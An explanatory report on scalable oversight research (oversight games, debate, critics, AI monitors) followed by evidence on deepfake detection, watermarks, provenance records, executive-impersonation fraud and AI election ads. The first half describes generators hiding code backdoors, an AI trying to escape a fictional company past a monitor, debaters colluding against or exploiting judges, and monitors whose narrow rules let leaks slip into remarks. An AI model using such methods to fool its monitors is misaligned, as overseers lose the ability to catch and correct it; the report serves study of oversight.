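Two models of equal general ability may be unequally good at deceiving and at detecting deception. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, study this by treating oversight as a game between an overseer and a generator that tries to evade it. They give every model two Elo ratings per game, one for each role. The overseer's chance of winning is

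1 ÷ (1 + 10^((generator's rating − overseer's rating) ÷ 400)).

Equal ratings give each side a 50% chance. An overseer rated 400 points below the generator wins about 9% of the time.

The researchers then compare these game ratings with each model's general ability, measured by its Chatbot Arena rating. They expect game ratings to stay flat at first, because a model below some minimum ability can't play the game at all. Above that minimum, they expect ratings to rise linearly until a second plateau, where more ability no longer helps.

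A counting game shows why the second plateau exists. Two players take turns raising a count by 1 to 4, and whoever says 21 wins. The player who starts can always win by saying 1, 6, 11, 16 and 21. The researchers asked language models to write programs that play this game. Once a program uses the winning strategy, a more capable model can't write a better one. The results roughly matched the expected curve.

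Between the plateaus, the slope is the number of points a model's game rating rises for each extra point of general ability. Suppose the overseer has a game rating of 1,000 and the generator has 1,100, and both then gain 500 points of general ability.

| Slopes | Overseer's rating | Generator's rating | Overseer wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the gain | 1,000 | 1,100 | 36% |
| Overseer 0.8, generator 0.2 | 1,400 | 1,200 | 76% |
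| Overseer 0.2, generator 0.8 | 1,100 | 1,500 | 9% |

The same general progress can therefore help or hurt oversight, even if the gap in general ability doesn't change. If only the generator gains the 500 points, the overseer's chance falls to 24% when the generator's slope is 0.2 and to 5% when it is 0.8. If the generator's slope is zero, a widening capability gap does no harm.

Engels and colleagues estimated the slopes in four games. In Mafia, five villagers try to identify the one killer among them. In Debate, a judge hears two models argue for opposite answers. In Backdoor Code, the overseer looks for a hidden malfunction in a program. In Wargames, an AI tries to escape from a fictional company while a monitor tries to stop it, and another model decides what happens.

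| Game | Overseer's skill as general ability rises | Generator's skill | Success at a gap of 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Rises | Flat | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Rises faster | Rises | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Nearly flat | Rises steeply | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Rises | Mostly flat | 9.4% |

The success rates are projected from the fitted lines and apply to a chain of oversight, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks a stronger one still. Every step must succeed, so two steps that each work 80% of the time succeed together only 64% of the time. The researchers report the result for the best number of steps, which may be one.

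Debate has by far the highest success rate, at 51.7%, but a judge would be right 50% of the time by guessing. Random play almost never wins the other games. The debate result is therefore no evidence that a judge can reliably oversee a model 400 points above it. Wargames has the lowest success rate despite its favorable slopes, so a generator's initial advantage can outweigh them.

Backdoor Code has the most worrying slopes. Stronger models more often wrote backdoors that worked, but the overseer was about equally likely to notice a working backdoor whichever model wrote it, so the slopes don't mean that stronger models hide their backdoors better. The games are also simple. People could often spot the backdoors easily, and a model that role-plays an escape might not be able to carry one out.

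### Using the generator's skill to find errors

An overseer can use some of the generator's ability by asking a capable model to criticize the answer. According to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), William Saunders and colleagues found in 2022 that larger models wrote answers that were harder to criticize but were also better critics. Critics sometimes invent problems, so a judge has to check the criticism too.

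Elasky and colleagues tested when a critic helps a judge. One model solved a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle and argued for its solution. A second copy of the model then agreed or disagreed, and a weaker judge decided whether the solution was correct. The researchers compared this judge with one that received only the first model's defense. They averaged how well the judge identified correct solutions and how well it identified wrong ones, so a judge that approves everything scores poorly.

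| Generator and critic | Judge | Generator solves alone | Judge solves alone | Gain from critic (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.5% | 28.8% | +15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5% | 12.5% | +14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7% | 65.2% | +14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 67.7% | 59.0% | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 |

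The critic helped in the two pairs with the largest capability gaps, so a large gap doesn't rule out useful oversight. In the three pairs with a clear gain, most of the improvement came from identifying wrong solutions. The share of wrong solutions that the judge approved fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while the judge rejected about as many correct solutions as before. A simpler prompt cut the gain for the larger Qwen pair to 7.3 points.

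In all five pairs, models were better at checking solutions than at finding them, which supports the claim that checking is easier. They solved 60 to 74% of the tasks but, as critics, judged 76 to 91% of solutions correctly. However, the judge gained from the critic only when the critic was better than the judge at recognizing wrong solutions and the judge tested the critic's objections.

The gpt-oss judge is an example of what happens when these conditions aren't met. Without a critic, the judge did its own check of the solution in 67 to 82% of its correct verdicts. With a critic, it did so in only 16 to 31%, because it mostly summarized what the critic had said. A critic can therefore make a judge check solutions less often without making it more accurate. However, these conditions are based on only five pairs and may not hold elsewhere.

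A single criticism produced nearly all of the benefit, and further rounds of argument changed few verdicts. Where the critic helped, the judge's score was within three points of the critic's. The judge was in effect relying on the critic's ability, which is useful only if the critic is honest. The critics in this study were free to give their own assessments, and nobody had instructed them to protect a wrong solution.

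### How persuasive debaters can lead to correct answers

Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a method of oversight in 2018. Two models argue for different answers, and each has an incentive to expose the other's errors. This is meant to avoid relying on one honest critic.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, tested debate on questions about a text that the debaters could read and the judge could not. Judges chose the correct answer more often when the debaters were more persuasive, even though one debater in each pair was arguing for the wrong answer.

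Part of the explanation is that the two debaters' skills largely cancel out, which may also be why the debaters' line was flat in Engels and colleagues' work. The debater with the correct answer usually has better evidence in the text, and a skilled debater is better at finding it and explaining why it matters. The opponent also improves but has less evidence to use. The judge's accuracy rises only if skill helps the truthful side more. It would stay the same if both sides gained equally, and fall if skilled debaters were especially good at making false answers look true.

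When a judge hears from only one adviser, no opponent counters the adviser's arguments. Suppose a judge working alone is right 60% of the time, and an adviser persuades the judge 80% of the time. If the adviser argues for the correct answer in half the cases and the wrong answer in the other half, the judge is right in 80% of the first group and 20% of the second, or 50% overall. A more persuasive adviser would lower the judge's accuracy in the second group by as much as it raised it in the first.

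Researchers call this arrangement consultancy. Comparing it with debate can be unfair because many experiments force the adviser to defend a wrong answer half the time, while an honest adviser would usually choose the answer it believed. If an adviser that chooses its own answer is right 80% of the time and always convinces the judge, the judge is also right 80% of the time. Elasky and colleagues let their advisers choose for this reason. The forced version is closer to the problem of manipulation, though, because the overseer doesn't know whether the adviser is honest.

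In experiments where the judge can't read the source text, much of debate's advantage may come from quotations that give the judge new information. According to Elasky and colleagues, the advantage shrinks when the judge can read the text too. They also cite a 2024 study by Zachary Kenton and colleagues in which debate helped little or not at all on tasks where the judge could see everything. Debate may therefore help more when the judge lacks facts than when the judge can't follow the reasoning.

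A dishonest debater might also make an argument too long or tangled for anyone to check. Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps, one of them is wrong, and the judge has time to check ten. If the opponent can point to the wrong step, the judge only needs to check that one. If the opponent can't find it, the judge has a 1% chance of finding it by checking ten steps at random. The judge can't simply reject long arguments, because some true claims need them. In 2025, Jonah Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed a form of debate that aims to reduce this problem, but Elasky and colleagues did not test it.

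Debate also fails if the two models cooperate. Engels and colleagues assume that debaters will oppose each other, but acknowledge that advanced models might work together to deceive the judge.

### Debate with human and AI judges in 2026

Most recent debate experiments use AI judges, but Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) also recruited 507 people as judges for *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. The questions covered ten scientific and technological developments that few people know well, such as supersonic aircraft and mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). About half the judges started with a false belief about the general topic. Each judge chose between a true and a false statement, read a short debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again.

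| What people read or did | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate, then a question on a related point | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| Debate, then a weighted group vote | 45.8% | 65.3% |

The improvements from debate alone and from debate with a group vote were statistically significant. The other two changes were not, so the paper's claim that the benefit carries over to related questions is too strong.

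The main result is also less impressive than the 16-point gain suggests. The percentages fit a group of 92 people, so the judges' final accuracy of 57.6% has a margin of error of about plus or minus ten points, and they may have ended up no better than guessing. They also started out much less accurate than the people who talked to a single adviser, so they had more room to improve. The two groups' final scores differ by only nine points, which could easily be chance with groups this small. Larger groups that start at the same accuracy would give a clearer answer.

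AI judges benefited less consistently. Among those not assigned a starting belief, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that was not quite statistically significant. Adding more AI judges to a panel did not significantly improve its accuracy. When similar judges discussed a case, a minority with the right answer gave it up more often than a minority with the wrong answer corrected itself, while the opposite happened in more varied panels.

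Very weak judges may do better when the models collaborate instead of debating. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) had two models work through their disagreements step by step and give the judge the result. Compared with debate, this improved the weakest judge's results by 6.3% on average, but stronger judges did 2.8 to 3.7% worse. The weakest judge probably found one agreed line of reasoning easier to check than two opposing ones. These figures come from one pair of models, and agreement offers less protection if both models make the same error or both try to deceive the judge.

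Researchers have also begun to train models through debate, which gives debaters repeated practice at winning over a particular judge. Carro and colleagues describe a 2026 study by Wells and colleagues in which this training improved accuracy in mathematics, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses. In another 2026 study that they cite, Kenton and colleagues found that debate training reduced the exploitation of flawed rewards compared with standard training on an AI judge's feedback. Debate training can therefore reduce the problem Wen and colleagues were looking for, but it hasn't eliminated it.

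### Telling monitors what to compare

Developers increasingly use AI models to monitor other models. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) that many of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening, some faster than it had expected.

A monitor can also miss errors that are easy to see. *The Oversight Gap* (Xu, 2026) measured how far monitors fall short of the best possible score. Each monitor read a customer's request for personal information and an assistant's reply, then decided whether the reply had leaked another customer's data. No generator tried to deceive the monitor, so the test measured only how well the monitor used its evidence.

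Xu controlled the total variation distance (TV) between normal replies and leaks. At a TV of 0, a leak might give one plausible delivery address instead of another, and no monitor that sees only the exchange can do better than guessing. At a TV of 1, the leaked value is of the wrong type, such as a blood type in place of an address, so a 20-line program that checks the type gets every case right.

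Nine language models averaged 60.9% on these easy cases, 39.1 points below the best possible score, and the best model reached 70%. The shortfall had almost no relationship to the models' general capability (a rank correlation of 0.15), but with only nine models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.7. The results therefore can't rule out a substantial effect of capability, despite the claim in the paper's subtitle that the problem "is not capability". The models included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, which are well behind current ones.

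Xu added one sentence to the instructions, asking whether the stated value was the right kind for the requested field. Average accuracy among the seven models that took this test rose from 58.9% to 83.8%, which closed 61% of the gap to perfect accuracy. At a TV of 0, the added sentence made no difference, as is mathematically necessary. Most of the shortfall therefore came from the models not knowing what to check, though the remaining 16 points could still reflect limited ability.

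The monitors need more evidence to catch the leaks that look like normal replies. Xu tried giving them the customer's true record, or the result of rerunning the same request with different data from other customers. The monitors did much better when they also had an explicit rule for comparing the two values.

| Evidence | Accuracy without a rule | Accuracy with a rule |
|---|---|---|
| The exchange alone | 50.5% | 50.4% |
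| A second run of the request | 65.8% | 90.0% |
| The customer's true record | 68.2% | 100% |

In the top right cell, the monitor had to imagine the second run. It usually repeated the value it had just read, and its guess matched the real result only 1.2% of the time. More reasoning can't replace missing evidence, but the monitors also failed to use much of the evidence they had until they received a rule for using it.

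The comparison rule didn't transfer reliably when Xu tested it on detecting sycophancy, in which a model changes its verdict to match the user's opinion. The monitor saw the answers the model gave when users with opposite opinions asked the same question. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 99% to 89% when it received the rule, and GPT-4o mini did no better than guessing with or without it.

A precise rule can also lead monitors to miss leaks it doesn't cover. When a reply could leak data in the requested field or in a passing remark, monitors told to compare only the requested field caught 99.7% of leaks in that field but only 1.4% of those in remarks. Monitors told to flag any difference caught 90.4% of the leaks in remarks, but they also flagged 75.7% of normal replies. An attacker who knew about the narrow rule could put the leak in a remark.

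## Evidence from fraud, elections and detection tools in use

In laboratory tests, researchers choose the fakes and participants lose little by being wrong. Records from actual use cover the fakes that people circulate and the money victims lose to them, but nobody controls which cases get recorded.

### Detectors on fakes collected online

In *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, Chandra, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested detectors on 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images from 2024. For every item, real or fake, someone who suspected it was fake had either uploaded it to TrueMedia.org, a free detection service used mainly by journalists, or flagged it on social media. The table compares six detectors' AUROC on these items with their AUROC on the test data in their original papers. For the last column, the researchers retrained each detector on 60% of the new collection and tested it on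 the rest.

| Detector | Medium | Original test data | 2024 collection | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenConViT | Video | 0.96 | 0.63 | 0.82 |
| FTCN | Video | 0.87 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| AASIST | Audio | 1.00 | 0.43 | 0.91 |
| P3 | Audio | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| UFD | Images | 0.94 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| NPR | Images | 0.98 | 0.53 | 0.73 |

The paper reports that AUROC fell by an average of 50% for video, 48% for audio and 45% for images. An AUROC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, so a detector that drops 50%, from 1.00 to 0.50, has lost all its ability to tell real from fake. The video figure looks too large, because the scores in the paper's table give an average fall of 41%. The average would be 50% if GenConViT scored 0.37 instead of the 0.63 in the table. Since 0.37 is 1 minus 0.63, the researchers may have reversed GenConViT's ranking of real and fake videos in one place but not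 the other.

Retraining helped the audio detectors most. GenConViT and FTCN, which detect fake video, had been 21.3% less accurate on videos that seemed to come from diffusion models than on other videos, and retraining cut that gap to 5.4%. Most of the gap therefore came from unfamiliarity with such videos, as in many of the controlled benchmarks. But the researchers retrained and tested on fakes from the same year, so the gains may not carry over to later generators.

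Commercial tools did better than most free ones. The best of 22 commercial models reached an AUROC of 0.79 on video, 0.93 on audio and 0.90 on images. The audio score may be too high, because when the team couldn't trace a recording to a source, they labelled it fake only if it had audible signs of fakery and at least two commercial detectors flagged it.

Chandra and colleagues estimate that human analysts would be at least 90% accurate, because their labellers disagreed on fewer than 10% of the items they double-checked. The labellers ran reverse image searches, read fact-checks and compared clips with the full original recordings, while the detectors saw only the file. The accuracy gap between analysts and detectors therefore partly reflects this outside information.

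### Commercial tools on political fakes

Lin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Fit for Purpose?*, tested detectors on 232 images and 173 videos from the Political Deepfakes Incident Database, which collects items that circulated on social media between 2018 and September 2025. Most of the test items were fake, so labelling everything fake would have been right for 86.2% of the images and 81.5% of the videos. Only four of the nine commercial tools were more accurate than that on images, and none of the three tested on videos were. The best academic or government detector had an AUROC of 0.75 on images and 0.74 on videos.

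Accuracy is a poor guide when so few items are real. The table instead gives catch rates and false alarm rates, calculated from the accuracy and share of missed fakes that the paper reports for each tool.

| Tool | Medium | AUROC | Catch rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reality Defender | Images | 0.96 | 94% | 13% |
| AI or Not | Images | 0.95 | 88% | 3% |
| Hive Moderation | Images | 0.94 | 82% | 3% |
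| GPT-5 | Images | 0.97 | 82% | 0% |
| AI or Not | Videos | 0.59 | 83% | 59% |
| Hive Moderation | Videos | 0.78 | 34% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | Videos | 0.85 | 63% | 6% |

The leading tools were good at images and much worse at videos. AI or Not caught most of the fake videos but also flagged more than half of the real ones. Lin and colleagues suggest that Hive often mistakes real videos for fakes, but in their results it had the opposite problem, missing 66% of the fakes. The false alarm rates are very rough because the test used only about 32 real items of each kind. Even a tool with no false alarms on 32 real images could have a true rate of around 10%.

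GPT-5, a general-purpose model, had the highest AUROC of these tools on both images and videos. It may have had help that a detector doesn't usually get, because every test item had already gone through outside verification. A model could have seen a debunked fake in its training data or found the fact-check online. Lin and colleagues mention online retrieval as a possible reason the paid models did better than the free ones. Such help is useful against old fakes that are reposted, but not against new ones that haven't been fact-checked.

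The U.S. National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is preparing more realistic tests. NIST's *GenAI* describes a benchmark that starts with synthetic faces of nonexistent people, swaps faces and bodies or changes the context, and selects detector attacks that still look realistic to people. NIST's *Guardians of Forensic Evidence* describes a related program meant to teach forensic examiners to test their own software. Its sample kit includes real and manipulated media, a scoring package and technical guidance. Detectors are trained on older generation methods, then tested on output from both older and newer ones, including compressed files.

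In August 2026, NIST was still developing the forensic program and had not yet reported findings. The program scores tools by AUROC, so an examiner would still have to measure a tool's catch rate at a false alarm rate a court would accept.

### What stopped real frauds

In *Detecting Deception, Not Deepfakes*, the May 2026 version of their paper on fraud, Ho and colleagues review three well-known impersonations of company executives.

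In 2019, criminals used a clone of a chief executive's voice to tell an executive at a UK energy firm to send €220,000 to a supposed Hungarian supplier. The executive paid, but a follow-up call aroused suspicion because of what the caller asked for, not how the voice sounded.

In 2024, an employee of the engineering firm Arup joined a video conference with synthetic versions of several colleagues and authorized transfers of $25.5 million. Ho and colleagues report that the company discovered the fraud weeks later, when it reconciled its accounts. According to Hong Kong police, the employee at first suspected that the email setting up the deal was phishing, but stopped doubting it after seeing and hearing familiar people on the call. Of the three cases, this loss of suspicion is the clearest sign that fidelity itself did harm.

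Also in 2024, a Ferrari executive received WhatsApp messages and then a call from someone impersonating the chief executive, Benedetto Vigna, with a convincing clone of his voice. The executive asked a personal question that only Vigna could answer, and the attempt ended there without a loss.

Two of the three frauds succeeded, and a challenge question stopped the other, the Ferrari case. Ho and colleagues treat that case as a success for context over forensics, but a flaw in the fake may have helped. Bloomberg reported at the time that the executive had noticed slightly mechanical intonation in the voice, which deepened his existing doubts about the request. He might still have asked the question if the clone had been better, but one case isn't enough to tell.

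Help Net Security's *Deepfake detection is losing ground to generative models*, a news report on the paper, credits procedures with preventing deepfake fraud in documented cases, listing calls back to known numbers, confirmation through another channel, challenge questions and separate authorization. These controls are sensible, but a control stopped the fraud before payment in only one of the three cases it describes, Ferrari. The report also notes that detection software played no part in any of the outcomes. The accounts don't indicate that the companies were running such software on the calls, so the cases can't show whether it would have worked.

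A later version of the paper adds a remote-hiring case in Tokyo. The applicant resisted meeting in person, and a credential check exposed the false identity before anyone analyzed the interview recording.

### When a procedure depends on fidelity

Calling back on a known number works equally well against any voice clone, but an employee may be much less likely to call if the clone is convincing.

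Suppose employees call back only when they are suspicious, and they suspect 40% of fake calls. They catch 40% of the fakes, and if a better voice clone cuts suspicion to 20%, they catch 20%. If company policy instead requires a call-back before every large transfer, and employees follow it 90% of the time whether or not they are suspicious, they catch 90% of the fakes with either clone. The Arup employee's suspicion faded on the video call, so a check that depended on suspicion would probably not have happened.

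A mandatory check can still fail. Staff may skip it when a superior is in a hurry, the real executive may be unreachable, and a criminal who has taken over the executive's phone will answer the call-back. Requiring a second person to approve the payment helps in some of these situations, unless the same video call convinces both people.

Ho and colleagues also point out that a company can use a call-back or challenge question without storing what people say. Software that screens for pressure tactics or inconsistent stories has to process the conversation, which raises privacy and consent problems. Such software may also perform differently across languages and workplaces.

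### Testing text for a watermark

A viewer who finds an anonymous post often has nobody to call to verify it. Developers can help by adding a signal to their generators' output. This signal can remain even when the writing is otherwise indistinguishable from a person's because, unlike a forensic trace, it doesn't depend on the generator making mistakes.

John Kirchenbauer and colleagues at the University of Maryland proposed a well-known text watermark in 2023. A simple version works like this:

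1. Before the model picks a word, a secret key and the previous word determine a random half of the vocabulary to favor.
2. The generator slightly raises the probability of the favored words and then picks as usual. The favored half changes from word to word, so a reader sees no pattern.
3. A detector with the key works out which words were favored at each point and counts how many of them appear.

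In text without the watermark, about half the words should be favored by chance. Suppose that 130 words in a 200-word passage are favored, when the detector expects 100. The standard deviation of the count is √(200 × ½ × ½) = 7.07, so

*z* = (130 − 100) ÷ 7.07 ≈ 4.2.

The passage's count of favored words is 4.2 standard deviations above what chance predicts. An unmarked passage would reach this score less than once in 50,000 tries. If the share of favored words stays the same, the score grows with the square root of the passage's length. With 65% favored words, a 50-word passage scores only 2.1, which about one in 60 unmarked passages would reach, while an 800-word passage scores 8.5. Real systems work with tokens instead of whole words, and a detector has to allow for repeated phrases because they aren't independent evidence.

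### Why a certain model leaves less room for the mark

The watermark works only if the model has a real choice of words. Suppose the model is equally likely to pick either of two words, and the watermark favors one by tripling its odds. The favored word's probability then rises from 50% to 75%.

Now suppose the model is 99% sure of one word, as when completing "the capital of France is". If the other word is favored, tripling its odds raises its probability from 1% to only 2.9%. If the likely word is favored, its probability rises from 99% to 99.7%. Each case is equally likely, so the model picks the favored word 51.3% of the time on average, barely more than the 50% expected by chance.

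The detector needs about 64 words to reach an expected *z* of 4 when the model's probabilities are evenly split at every step, but about 24,000 when the model gives one word a 99% probability at every step. A developer can strengthen the watermark, but forcing the model away from a nearly certain word would produce mistakes in the text.

Watermarking text depends on the generator having a choice of words, so short factual answers and computer code are hard to mark. For the same reason, some improvements in a generator make watermarking harder. Nik Khah and Bahreini found that assistant training made two small models' stories less surprising per token, which leaves less room for a watermark. Higher fidelity needn't have this effect, however. Human writers have many choices too, so a model that imitated them perfectly would still leave room for a watermark in most prose.

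Detecting a watermark shows only where the content came from. If no watermark is found, a person may have made the content, the generator may not add one, or editing may have made it undetectable.

### Signed records and missing ones

A watermark is part of the content itself, while a provenance record is a signed statement attached to the file. The main standard for these records comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group, and the records are usually called Content Credentials.

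A camera that supports the standard calculates a short digital fingerprint of the photograph, records it with details such as the time and the device, and signs the record with a private key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, then recalculate the fingerprint from the file. If someone has changed the picture without adding a new signed entry, the fingerprints won't match. Editing software can add its own entries, and an image generator can sign a statement that the picture is synthetic.

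A valid record shows that the signer vouched for this exact file, but a camera can sign a genuine photograph of a staged scene.

A missing camera record is stronger evidence of a fake when such records are common. Suppose that 1% of pictures are fakes posing as photographs, and that 1% of those fakes carry a valid camera record. The table shows what an overseer can conclude from a picture without one.

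| Genuine photographs with a record | Genuine ones without a record | Fakes without a record | Chance that a picture without a record is fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 99% | 1.0% |
| 50% | 50% | 99% | 2.0% |
| 95% | 5% | 99% | 16.7% |

When few photographs have records, a missing record is almost no evidence that a photograph is fake. Even when nearly all photographs have records, most of those without one are still genuine in this example, because fakes are rare. Lin and colleagues warn about the opposite mistake, in which people see labels on some AI content and assume that anything unlabelled is trustworthy.

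Adoption of C2PA provenance records is growing but incomplete. OpenAI attaches them to images made in ChatGPT, and Google's Pixel 10 phones and some cameras from Leica, Nikon and Sony can sign photographs. Many older devices can't, and platforms often drop the records when they process an upload.

Google also adds an invisible watermark called SynthID to the output of its generators, and its Gemini assistant can check for it. In June 2026, Texas governor Greg Abbott posted an image of what appeared to be a female version of James Talarico, the Democratic Senate candidate. PolitiFact checked the image with Gemini, and the result indicated that Google AI had generated or edited most or all of it. The check established the image's origin but could not show whether anyone was likely to mistake it for a photograph.

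According to its list of upcoming challenges, NIST scheduled a public test of image watermarks for October 2026. The test covers how well systems embed watermarks and how well they detect them.

### The EU's marking duties

The European Union's AI Act requires companies that provide generators to mark synthetic images, audio, video and text in a form that software can detect, with exceptions that include tools that only assist with standard editing. Those who use AI to make deepfakes must also disclose that the material is artificial, though the requirements are lighter for obviously artistic or satirical work. Breaking these rules can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher for a large company.

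The Act set August 2, 2026 as the start date for these duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed giving generators already on the market until February 2, 2027 to meet the technical marking duty, without changing the date for new ones.

Marking rules should help most with content from large companies and from users who don't intend to deceive. Fraudsters already break the law, so they are unlikely to obey a labelling rule, and they can run openly available generators that add no mark. If mainstream services mark nearly everything they generate, an unmarked synthetic image might look suspicious, but an overseer would first need another way to tell that it is synthetic.

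### AI advertisements in the 2026 midterms

American campaigns used far more AI in 2026 than in 2024. In *GOP Lead in Senate Spending Narrows* (2026), the Wesleyan Media Project, a research group that tracks political advertising, counted $137 million of spending on AI ads. The money went to 220 videos made at least partly with AI that the group had found by October 11 (Rogelberg, *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*, 2026). The group had found less than $50,000 of such spending in the 2024 campaigns. Republican campaigns and committees produced 81% of the 2026 videos and paid 88% of the cost.

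More than 70% of the videos carried no disclosure that they used AI. Ridout and Franz (2026), in *We’ve tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads*, link the missing disclosures to a patchwork of state laws. A video without a disclosure is not necessarily deceptive, since some campaigns used AI only to replace stock footage, such as a shot of a handshake. By contrast, an ad for Ken Paxton, the Republican candidate for the Senate in Texas, showed an AI-generated Talarico writing in a Bible with a crayon and delivering an invented monologue about God and gender.

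PolitiFact examined fake clips of Talarico reading aloud social media posts that he had actually written. An origin detector would correctly flag the clips, but a fact-checker who looked only at the words would find that they were his.

The Wesleyan Media Project found the AI ads in its count by following news reports of such ads, searching for ads with an AI disclaimer and watching for AI visuals in the ads it already tracked (*Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican*, 2026). The group calls the result an undercount. The ads most likely to be missing are those with no disclaimer, no news coverage and no visible flaws, which include the most convincing fakes.

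Searching for disclaimers should also make the disclosure rate look higher than it is. Of the 220 videos, about 66 had a disclaimer and 154 did not. If the researchers found every video with a disclaimer but only half of those without one, the true number without one would be 308, or 82% of the total.

None of these figures measures whether the ads changed votes. Travis Ridout, a co-director of the project, told Fortune that voters may be influenced by false information even when they recognize that an ad is AI-generated. The experiments on labelled deepfakes support this, but they measured beliefs about an accusation, not votes.

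### Harm from crude fakes

A fake can be useful without being realistic. In February 2026, Paxton posted an AI ad showing his primary opponent, John Cornyn, dancing with the Democrat Jasmine Crockett. The Texas Tribune (2026) noted unnatural movements and people without faces in the background, and the ad ended with an AI disclaimer. The ad was meant more to insult Cornyn than to convince viewers that the dance was real, so better video would have added little.

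According to PolitiFact, people who spread misinformation in the 2024 election still relied largely on traditional techniques, such as staged pictures and real ones presented misleadingly. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton University examined 78 known uses of AI in elections around the world that year and found no deceptive intent in half of them. They argued that the deceptive ones would have been cheap to produce without AI. Lin and colleagues warn that splicing, cropping and other simple edits can be as persuasive and damaging as deepfakes, though detection efforts often overlook them.

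Fraud shows the same pattern. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center tracks losses from business email compromise, in which a criminal poses as an executive or supplier and asks for a payment. Recorded losses were about $1.8 billion in 2019, when voice cloning was still rare, so an ordinary email was evidently enough to convince many victims. Losses rose to about $2.8 billion in 2024, but the data don't separate cases with a cloned voice from those without one.

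These records show that crude methods can do a great deal of harm, but not how much more harm the same people would have done with better fakes. The Arup employee doubted the email but believed the video, so for at least some targets, realism determines whether the deception works.

### Real recordings dismissed as fake

Convincing fakes also give people an excuse to reject genuine evidence. In August 2024 Donald Trump claimed that a photograph of the crowd at Kamala Harris's rally at Detroit's airport was AI-generated. Reporters had been there, and other pictures and videos showed the same crowd. The Political Deepfakes Incident Database includes authentic items that people had wrongly called deepfakes, but it can't show how common such claims are.

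Kaylyn Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno ran five experiments with more than 15,000 American adults to test whether the excuse works. When participants read about a politician's scandal, a false claim that the story was misinformation increased support for the politician. When they saw the scandal on video, the claim had little effect on support. The experiments took place before convincing fake video was common. If viewers come to expect fakes, the excuse may work for video too, but only a new experiment could show whether that has happened.

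Ridout worries about a more general doubt, in which voters decide they can't know what to believe and so believe nothing. A count of fakes wouldn't measure this harm. A detector could add to it by flagging a genuine recording, which would give the person recorded an excuse to dismiss it as fake.

### Why incident records can't give a miss rate

To calculate a miss rate, an overseer has to know the total number of fakes, but incident records leave out the ones nobody noticed. A database listing 300 fake calls would look the same whether the true total was 400, in which case people missed a quarter of them, or 3,000, in which case they missed 90%.

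How a fraud is discovered also affects which cases are recorded. Missing money eventually shows up in the accounts, as it did at Arup. A fake job applicant who does the work, or a false rumor that costs nobody a measurable sum, may never be noticed. Companies may also keep embarrassing losses quiet, and an attempt that software blocks immediately is unlikely to be reported.

Trends are also hard to interpret. Ho and colleagues cite a roughly 40-fold rise in deepfake fraud between 2022 and 2024, based on reports from Sumsub, a company that sells identity checks. Chandra and colleagues cite Sumsub for a fourfold rise between 2023 and 2024 in the number of deepfakes detected in fraud. That number can rise because criminals try more often, because the company screens more people, or, more encouragingly, because its detectors improve.

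Rising losses are also hard to interpret. If 1,000 attempts succeed 10% of the time and each success costs the victim $100,000, the total loss is $10 million. If the total rises to $20 million a year later, criminals may have made 2,000 equally convincing attempts, succeeded twice as often in 1,000 attempts, or succeeded just as often against richer targets. Only the second explanation involves a higher success rate, and even that could come from a better script instead of a better voice.

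The FBI's loss totals for business email compromise reveal little on their own. Complaints fell from 23,775 in 2019 to 21,442 in 2024, while the average reported loss rose from about $75,000 to $129,000, so total losses rose because the average loss grew. Inflation, larger targets and more convincing impersonation could all have contributed, and the number of failed attempts is unknown.

Incident reports would be more useful if they included, as Ho and colleagues propose, what the attacker requested, when the victim decided and whether anyone or anything intervened first. Ho and colleagues also propose staged attacks, in which trained operators try to deceive participants over real phone and video channels. A company that arranged 200 such calls would know exactly how many its staff missed, and could repeat the exercise with a better voice clone to measure the effect of fidelity directly.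 Staff who know a test is coming may be unusually alert, so the results should include what they were told.

Criminals' own files are another possible source. Prosecutors in the November 2026 impersonation case allege that the group targeted thousands of companies. If seized records show how many of those companies received a call and how many paid, investigators could calculate a success rate that counts failed attempts that went unreported.
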